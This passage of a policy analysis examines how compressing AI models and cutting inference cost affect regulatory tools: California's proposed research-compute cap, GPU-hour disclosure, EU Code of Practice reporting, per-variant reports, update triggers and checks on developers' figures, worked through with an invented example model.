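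Cheaper inference can raise or lower the number of registered users. Lower prices may attract new customers to the developer's service. But if the developer has published the weights, compression also makes it easier for businesses to run their own copies. A business that runs the 4-bit version of the example model on a rented H100 does not have to register with the developer, so the number of registered users could fall even if actual use rises.

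The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, the US House bill, would count downloads as well as monthly users. This only partly addresses the problem, because one download could serve a single researcher or a company with millions of customers.

### A cap on the research share

California's SB 27 bill would cap the percentage of compute that a very large developer uses for frontier AI research and development. Lifland and colleagues explain that this category includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The cap would apply from 1 April 2027, but the bill leaves the percentage blank.

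Suppose a company uses 40 units of compute for research and 60 for serving customers, so its research share is 40 percent. It then compresses its model and can meet the same demand with 30 units. If it gives up the other 30, its research share rises to 40/70, or 57 percent, even though it is doing the same amount of research.

| What happens after serving becomes twice as cheap | Research | Serving | Idle | Research share |
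|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% |
| Same demand, spare chips given up | 40 | 30 | 0 | 57% |
| Same demand, spare chips idle but counted | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40% |
| Demand doubles | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% |
| Demand triples, company rents more chips | 40 | 90 | 0 | 31% |
| Same demand, spare chips moved to research | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% |

A cap of 50 percent would allow the company's original research but not the same research after compression. With 30 units for serving, the company would have to cut research to 30 units. If research and serving are the only uses of compute, the rule is:

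- permitted research = serving × cap / (1 − cap)

When a cap ties research compute to serving compute, halving the compute used for serving halves the permitted research, unless demand grows. A developer near the cap would have a reason to delay compressing its models, or to offer free answers to increase its serving total. Supporters who want to slow AI research may not mind a cap that gets stricter as serving needs less compute, but its strictness would also depend on customer demand. A company with a popular product could do more research than a rival with similar models and fewer customers.

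Compression can also save compute within research. Suppose 20 of the 40 research units run coding agents, and compression halves the compute needed for both those agents and serving. The same research and the same service then take 30 units each, so the research share is 50 percent, instead of the 57 percent it would be if compression saved compute only in serving.

### How to count the share

SB 27 counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them, according to Lifland and colleagues. This choice can greatly change the result. A developer could count the operations its chips actually perform, or multiply the hours they run by their rated speed. The second method gives the same share as counting chip-hours if all the chips are alike.

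Suppose the 40 research units run at 40 percent of peak speed and the 60 serving units at 10 percent. Research then accounts for 16 units of operations performed and serving for 6. The table uses the results for batches of 30, where 4-bit quantisation cuts the chip time for serving to a quarter.

| Change to the model that serves customers | Research share by chip-hours | Research share by operations performed |
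|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 73% |
| Factorised | 57% | 84% |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 73% | 73% |

Quantisation raises only the share measured in chip-hours, because it shortens running time without reducing the number of arithmetic operations. A developer with an uncompressed model would therefore prefer to count chip-hours, but after quantisation the choice of measure would make no difference.

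Lifland and colleagues warn that a developer could also minimise its reported research share by choosing which chips to use for research, and that a wider mix of chips would give it more room to do so. For example, a company's old chips might together be as fast as its new ones at 16 bits, but only the new ones run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. If it used the old chips for research and the new ones for serving, research would account for 50 percent of capacity by the 16-bit ratings and 33 percent by the 8-bit ratings.

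A start-up could also use a large developer's model for AI research without that compute counting toward the developer's cap. If ten of the 40 research units moved to a start-up that bought them as inference, the developer would report 30 units of research and 70 of serving. Lifland and colleagues worry that the start-up's results could get back to the developer.

The cap would be hard to enforce at first. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, developers would have to publish monthly reports showing how they divide their compute among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. Lifland and colleagues note that independent checks would begin only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, and that the regulator would have no power to audit the figures before then.

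Mowshowitz, who endorses the bill, reports that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, supports other provisions but worries about caps on a fraction of compute.

Even a well-measured compute cap might not slow research in proportion. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, even if they limited hardware to eight H100s. But the compute needed for the more demanding innovations has doubled each year, so caps could matter more in future.

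Under *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, the government would measure the capabilities of frontier models and use the results to adjust the minimum shares of compute that companies must allocate to particular uses. If research continued too fast because heavy customer demand allowed a large research budget, officials could change those shares.

### Disclosing GPU-hours by use

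*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes measuring GPU-hours, the time that chips spend on each activity, instead of operations. Each AI company would log all its workloads with their purpose, chip type, time and the person or account responsible. Inference entries would also record the model and the number of tokens, and research entries would link to any other jobs or agents that the work started.

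The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publish the conversion ratios. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then separate "capabilities" work from the rest. Capabilities work includes training more capable models, generating or filtering data for them, running experiments to improve algorithms, and any internal inference that supports this work. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work.

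The company would publish the resulting shares regularly, such as every two weeks, along with its method and estimated error rate. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random with each project's chance of selection in proportion to its compute. A third-party auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, then moving to a channel with stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial disclosures.

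Their example disclosure divides a company's GPU-hours as follows:

| Use | Share of GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers, output not used in training | 19% |
| Serving customers, output later used in training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Reporting idle chips separately makes some effects of more efficient inference easier to see. If this company halved the compute it needed for serving and left the spare chips unused, capabilities research would stay at 64 percent, while idle compute would rise from 7 to 17.5 percent. If it gave up the spare chips, they would drop out of the total and capabilities research would rise to about 72 percent.

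The 2 percent of output that later goes into training both helps customers and improves future models. Keeping it separate stops a company from describing all such work as customer service. Counting it as capabilities work would raise the capabilities share to 66 percent.

GPU-hours respond to anything that makes a model run faster, including better serving software and larger batches, while FLOP counts respond only to changes in arithmetic. GPU-hours also depend on demand, so a fall in serving hours could mean either a more efficient model or fewer customers. An auditor with access to the internal log could distinguish the two because it records tokens as well as hours. In batches of 30, the example model produces about 1.8 million tokens per H100-hour and the factorised version 3.6 million, a change that the published shares alone would not reveal.

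## What developers would have to report to make cost changes visible

EU officials can already ask developers how much compute their models use at inference, and a form in the EU's Code of Practice has a field for this figure. Factorising the example model would halve the figure. Quantising the model to 4 bits would leave the figure unchanged, even though the weights would then fit on one H100 instead of three. The other main reporting duties in the EU and California do not require developers to report the resources needed to run a model.

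### What existing reports would show

| Report | Would a compressed version appear? | Would a fall in inference cost appear? |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification of training compute | No, unless retraining raises the total | No |
| EU model documentation | Yes, as an updated version | FLOP would; memory and speed mostly would not |
| Model Report under the EU Code of Practice | If it materially changes the risk assessment | If it materially changes the risk assessment |
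| SB 53 transparency report | If the developer considers the change substantial | No |
| SB 53 summaries of risk from internal use | If the developer's assessment covers it | If the developer's assessment covers it |
| AI Office requests of August 2026 | Not among the subjects made public | Not among the subjects made public |

Factorisation would not change the training compute given in the example model's EU notification, so its developer would normally have no reason to notify again. The exception is when the European Commission has accepted an argument that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The developer must then notify the Commission of any substantial change in the facts behind that decision. The Commission advises developers who make this argument to include details such as the number of parameters and expected context length. Halving the parameters might therefore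 require a new notification, but halving the running cost alone probably would not.

Officials can learn more from the documentation that Annexes XI and XII require. The European Commission's form asks for the "benchmarked amount of computation used for inference", in FLOP and to two significant figures. The AI Office and national authorities can request this amount, but companies that build on the model do not receive it. Developers who sign the Code must update the form for new versions and keep the old ones, so officials could compare the amounts reported before and after a change.

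However, the developer chooses the task. Generating 100,000 tokens as short answers takes the original example model 2.0 × 10^16 FLOP and the factorised version 1.0 × 10^16. If the developer switched to a single text of 100,000 tokens for the second test, the factorised version would need about 2.6 × 10^16, because attention takes more compute on long texts and factorisation does not reduce it. The factorised version would then appear to need 30 percent more compute than the original. The form requires a description of the task, so an official could notice the switch but would still not have a comparable figure.

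The inference field exists because the AI Act requires developers to document energy consumption. Energy use at inference also depends on factors outside the model, so the Commission asks only for the compute. The Commission could set a standard measurement method in a delegated act, but this may take time. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists the review of the compute threshold as a Commission priority and energy reporting as "de-prioritised".

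The form also has a field for the hardware required to use a model, which could show the move from three H100s to one. But the information in this field is meant for companies that build on the model, not for the AI Office, and a developer that offers the model only through its own servers can enter "N/A".

The Code's rules for models with systemic risk come closer to covering cheaper inference. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers give the AI Office a Model Report in which they explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation, and "increase in inference compute" is one of the examples. The examples don't include a fall in cost, which can have the same effect if users spend the saving on more attempts. The chapter also tells developers to consider the computing resources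 available at inference time. If a deliberate change to a model requires an updated report, the developer must finish the report before releasing the changed version.

This wording could cover the factorised example model, but the developer decides whether the change is material. A developer who tests one answer at a time may find the factorised version slightly weaker and conclude that the old assessment still holds.

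California's transparency reports do not cover running cost, but the confidential summaries that large developers must send to the state's Office of Emergency Services could reveal more. These summarize any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and are normally due every three months, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). A careful assessment would mention cheaper inference, because it lets a developer run more copies of a model internally, but the law does not require developers to report the number of copies or their cost.

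The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the subjects included protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and the monitoring of models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not mention inference cost. The AI Office could still ask for it in a later request, and a company that ignores a formal request can eventually face a fine.

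### A report for each deployed variant

A developer could file a short report for each deployed variant, meaning each set of weights at a particular precision. The table lists possible fields. "Existing" fields are part of a current rule, "proposed" fields are ones someone has suggested collecting, and "new" fields are suggestions based on gaps in current rules and proposals.

| Field | Status | Closest rule or proposal |
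|---|---|---|
| Parent model | Existing | EU form, for models based on others already on the market |
| Method of change | New | None |
| Compute spent on the change | Existing in part | Included in the training total, but not shown separately |
| Total parameters | Existing | EU form |
| Active parameters | New | None |
| Bits per parameter | New | None |
| Memory for weights | New | None |
| Smallest suitable hardware | Existing in part | EU form, for companies that build on the model |
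| FLOP per token | Existing in part | EU form, for a task the developer chooses |
| Throughput at stated hardware, batch size and context length | Proposed in part | Dean and Larsen's log of tokens and GPU-hours |
| Cost of a fixed task at a fixed success rate | New | None |
| Repeated capability and safety tests | Existing in part | EU Code, after a material change |
| Volume served | Proposed | Dean and Larsen's log of tokens by model |

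A report with just one of these measures would miss some savings. Quantisation reduces bits per parameter and memory use, while factorisation reduces parameter count, memory use and FLOP. Faster serving software changes only throughput and cost.

Reports need a separate field for the compute spent on a change because it is too small to show up in the training total. An official who sees 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for both versions of the example model cannot tell whether the developer retrained the second one. The separate figure would also help officials apply the one-third rule when another company makes the change.

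Developers would have to report throughput together with the conditions under which they measured it. A useful report would give results for both a single request and a large batch, because quantisation can speed up a single request without speeding up a large batch.

### Cost per successful task

Cost per token leaves out how many tokens an attempt takes and how often attempts succeed. For a user who stops at the first success, the average cost is:

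- cost per success = cost per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

Suppose four H100s, rented for $8 an hour in total, generate 1,000 tokens per second with the original example model and 1,500 with the factorised version. A million tokens then cost $2.22 with the original and $1.48 with the factorised version, a third less. But suppose the factorised version writes 1,200 tokens per attempt instead of 1,000 and solves a hard programming task in 4 percent of attempts instead of 5. Each success then costs 4.4 cents with either version.

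To compare reports, officials would also need a fixed success rate. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and attempts are independent, the number needed for a 90 percent chance of at least one success is:

- attempts = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For the hard task, this gives 45 attempts costing 10.0 cents with the original and 57 attempts costing 10.1 cents with the factorised version. On a routine task that both versions solve more than 90 percent of the time, one attempt is enough, so the cost falls by the full third. The same factorisation can therefore make routine tasks much cheaper without making hard tasks any cheaper. A report that covered only one task, or an average of many, might not show this difference.

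The formula applies to one task at a time. Because success rates vary between tasks, officials could not calculate the cost for a whole set from its average success rate. Testers would instead have to run repeated attempts and record the cost of solving a given share of the tasks, such as half, including the cost of checking the answers.

Testers should also use a fixed price for chip time, so that a fall in rental prices doesn't look like an improvement in the model. Actual prices matter for access, but officials can look those up separately.

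### The example model before and after factorisation

The table shows a completed report for both versions. The speed test used four H100s handling 30 requests at a time, each with up to 1,000 tokens of context. The costs marked "calculated" depend on the invented speeds and success rates.

| Field | Original | Factorised | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent model | None | Example model | Invented |
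| Method | None | Factorisation with r = d/4, then recovery training on 10 billion tokens | Invented |
| Compute spent on the change | None | 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Calculated |
| Total and active parameters | 100 billion | 50 billion | Calculated |
| Bits per parameter | 16 | 16 | Invented |
| Memory for weights | 200 GB | 100 GB | Calculated |
| Fewest H100s that can hold the weights | 3 | 2 | Calculated |
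| FLOP per token, short texts | 2 × 10^11 | 10^11 | Calculated |
| Throughput in the speed test | 1,000 tokens per second | 1,500 tokens per second | Invented |
| Cost per million tokens | $2.22 | $1.48 | Calculated |
| Routine task: success per attempt | 93% | 91% | Invented |
| Routine task: cost of a 90% chance | 0.22 cents | 0.15 cents | Calculated |
| Hard task: success per attempt | 5% | 4% | Invented |
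| Hard task: cost of a 90% chance | 10.0 cents | 10.1 cents | Calculated |
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 95% | Invented |
| Tokens served per day | 10 billion | 14 billion | Invented |

FLOP per token halves, but throughput rises by only 50%, in line with the smaller gains that researchers have measured on real chips. An official who saw only the FLOP figure would overestimate the saving.

In this example, the change in refusals needs the most attention. The factorised version complies with 5 percent of harmful requests instead of 2 percent. If harmful requests stayed the same share of total use, the higher compliance rate and the rise in volume would together produce 3.5 times as many harmful answers (2.5 × 1.4). Neither the training compute nor the cost per token would show this increase.

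### When to update the report

A report is useful only if the developer updates it at the right time. A rule could require an update when the cost per task falls by a set amount, when the model fits on a smaller class of hardware, when a test result changes, or on a fixed date. The next table applies the first three triggers to the example model, with the cost trigger set at a 25 percent fall. The hardware classes are several data-centre chips, one data-centre chip and one consumer graphics card.

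| Change | Cost per task falls by 25% | Smaller class of hardware | Test result changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised | Yes for the routine task, no for the hard one | No, it still needs two H100s | Yes |
| Quantised to 4 bits | Yes in small batches, not in very large ones | Yes, one H100 | Perhaps slightly |
| Factorised and quantised to 4 bits | Yes for the routine task | Yes, a graphics card with 32 GB | Yes |
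| Serving software 1.5 times as fast | Yes | No | No |

The cost trigger is the most direct, but a developer could avoid it by making several smaller changes. Three successive cuts of 20 percent would nearly halve the cost, though none would reach the 25 percent threshold. Officials could prevent this by measuring the fall from the cost in the last filed report instead of the previous version's cost.

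A hardware trigger is easier to apply because it depends mainly on the size of the weights, which the developer knows exactly. It also marks the point where many more people can run a model themselves. It matters less for a model that the developer runs only on its own servers, because customers don't need to own the hardware. The hardware classes would need revising as consumer hardware improves, because more people can then run the same model.

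A changed test result is the best sign that an old risk assessment no longer applies, but small changes can be noise. With 1,000 attempts on the hard task for each version, a fall from 5 to 4 percent could easily be chance. With 10,000 attempts each, the same fall would be more than three times the standard error of the difference. At the costs in the example, the chip time for both tests would cost about $40. Tests that need human experts or laboratory work cost far more, so a developer could not repeat them for every small change.

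Reports due on fixed dates would reveal gradual changes that don't trigger a report in any other way. The European Commission's Code already requires developers to update the Model Reports for their most capable models at least every six months. But a developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and "affordances" (roughly, what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) have not changed. It could argue that this exemption covers a model that has only become cheaper to run.

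These triggers work best together. A developer could file a report before releasing a variant that needs a smaller class of hardware or cuts the cost of any standard task by at least 25 percent. It could report volume and smaller changes every six months. A developer that adopted faster serving software would have to report new speed and cost figures, but would not need new safety tests if the outputs stayed the same.

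### Burden, secrecy and choice of tests

A developer might run the same model at three precisions, on four kinds of chip and with three settings for different customers, which would give 36 combinations. Filing one report per set of weights would reduce this to three reports, each with extra lines for speeds on different chips. Most of the fields for parameters, bits and memory take minutes to fill in. Testing takes longer, so a rule could exempt variants that serve very few tokens and are not available for download.

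Officials also need time to read the reports. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. If 200 models had five variants each, the unit would receive at least 1,000 reports and would probably need software to compare the figures and select which reports to read closely.

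Developers have good reasons to keep some fields secret. Publishing FLOP per token would reveal the approximate number of active parameters, which is FLOP per token divided by two. A competitor who knew the cost per token could also estimate the developer's profit margin by comparing that cost with the public price.

Confidential filing would protect this information, and both the EU and California already use it for other reports. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the Model Report with only the redactions that national security laws require, while the public may see a summary that omits sensitive commercial details. California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). That exemption covers incidents, so a California law requiring variant reports would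 need a similar one.

The public could still receive figures in bands, provided the bands were narrower than the EU form's ranges for parameters. If the top of each band were twice the bottom, halving a model's FLOP per token would move it down exactly one band. The example model would go from 2–4 × 10^11 FLOP per token to 1–2 × 10^11. A competitor would know its size only to within a factor of two. For cost, a developer could publish an index that sets the first version at 100. The factorised version would score 67 on the routine task and 101 on the hard one, which would show the change without revealing the actual cost.

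A developer could still choose flattering tests even if its reports were confidential. The developer of the example model could report only the routine task if it wanted to advertise a saving, or only the hard task if it wanted to avoid an update. Requiring standard hardware, batch sizes, context length, chip price and tasks would prevent this. Officials would have to keep some tasks secret so that developers could not train their models on them.

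Standard conditions have drawbacks too. Chips go out of use, so officials would need to run old and new tests side by side for a while to keep the figures comparable. Developers might also tune their software for the test, or serve customers much more efficiently than in the test. They could file a second figure from their real operations for officials to compare with the standard one.

Published weights are harder to cover because the developer may never see the versions that other people make. According to Ansari, models on users' own hardware limit what oversight through commercial providers can cover. The original developer could test in advance the 8-bit and 4-bit versions that other people are likely to make. A company that publishes or serves a different version could file a shorter report listing the parent model, method, memory use and results from a few standard tests, even if it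 falls below the one-third rule. Websites that host models could collect the same information when someone uploads a file.

Some small companies, which lawmakers have so far tried to spare, would have to file these shorter reports. But in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be needed. No practical reporting system would cover private users who compress a model for themselves.

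### Checking the figures

Erben and colleagues suggest verifying a declared training total by checking that the architecture-based and hardware-based estimates agree, as they do for the example model.

The current form makes this check imprecise because developers can report hardware use in chip-days to as few as one significant figure. The developer could enter 3 × 10^5 H100-days when the true number was anywhere from 250,000 to 350,000. At 40 percent utilisation, that is between 0.86 × 10^25 and 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the European threshold.

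Utilisation is a bigger problem because developers often calculate it by dividing the architecture-based total by the number of operations their chips could have done at full speed. If they then use this percentage in the hardware-based estimate, the two totals will agree even if the number of training tokens is wrong. An independent check needs a separate source for utilisation, such as counters on the chips.

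Other records can help officials check a developer's figures. Erben and colleagues note that companies that rent out computing power could confirm how much a developer used without seeing its trade secrets. The EU form also asks for the energy used in training. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so the example model's 8.3 million chip-hours come to about 5,800 MWh for the chips alone at full power. If the developer reported 2,000 MWh, officials would have reason to question one of the two figures.

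The same approach works for inference. In the speed test, the original example model performs 2 × 10^14 FLOP per second on four chips with a combined peak of 4 × 10^15, which is 5 percent utilisation. The factorised version reaches only 3.75 percent. An official who assumed 5 percent for the factorised version would estimate 1.33 × 10^11 FLOP per token, which is a third too high. The hardware-based method therefore requires a new measurement of utilisation for each compressed model.

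Memory speed limits how many tokens per second a model can produce, regardless of utilisation. Four H100s can read the original model's weights about 66 times a second, so a batch of 30 requests can produce at most about 1,980 tokens per second. The limit for the factorised version is about 3,960. If a developer reported 5,000 without using speculative decoding, which produces several tokens each time the weights are read, the reported speed, the batch size or the memory figure would have to be wrong.

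Neither method measures quality, since a well-made compressed model and a badly damaged one could have the same chip-hours and parameters. The methods also can't reveal a training run that the developer never declared. To detect undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues consider protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has since opened a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models.

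The estimates also cannot show which version customers receive. A developer could file test results for the 16-bit model and serve a 4-bit one. Ansari lists companies that lie about which model they have deployed among the threats that oversight of inference must handle. He finds no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models. For ordinary commercial services, officials could buy access under another name and run the standard tests themselves. If the developer had reported a 98 percent refusal rate and the service refused only 90 percent of the same requests, officials could ask to see the weights the service was using.
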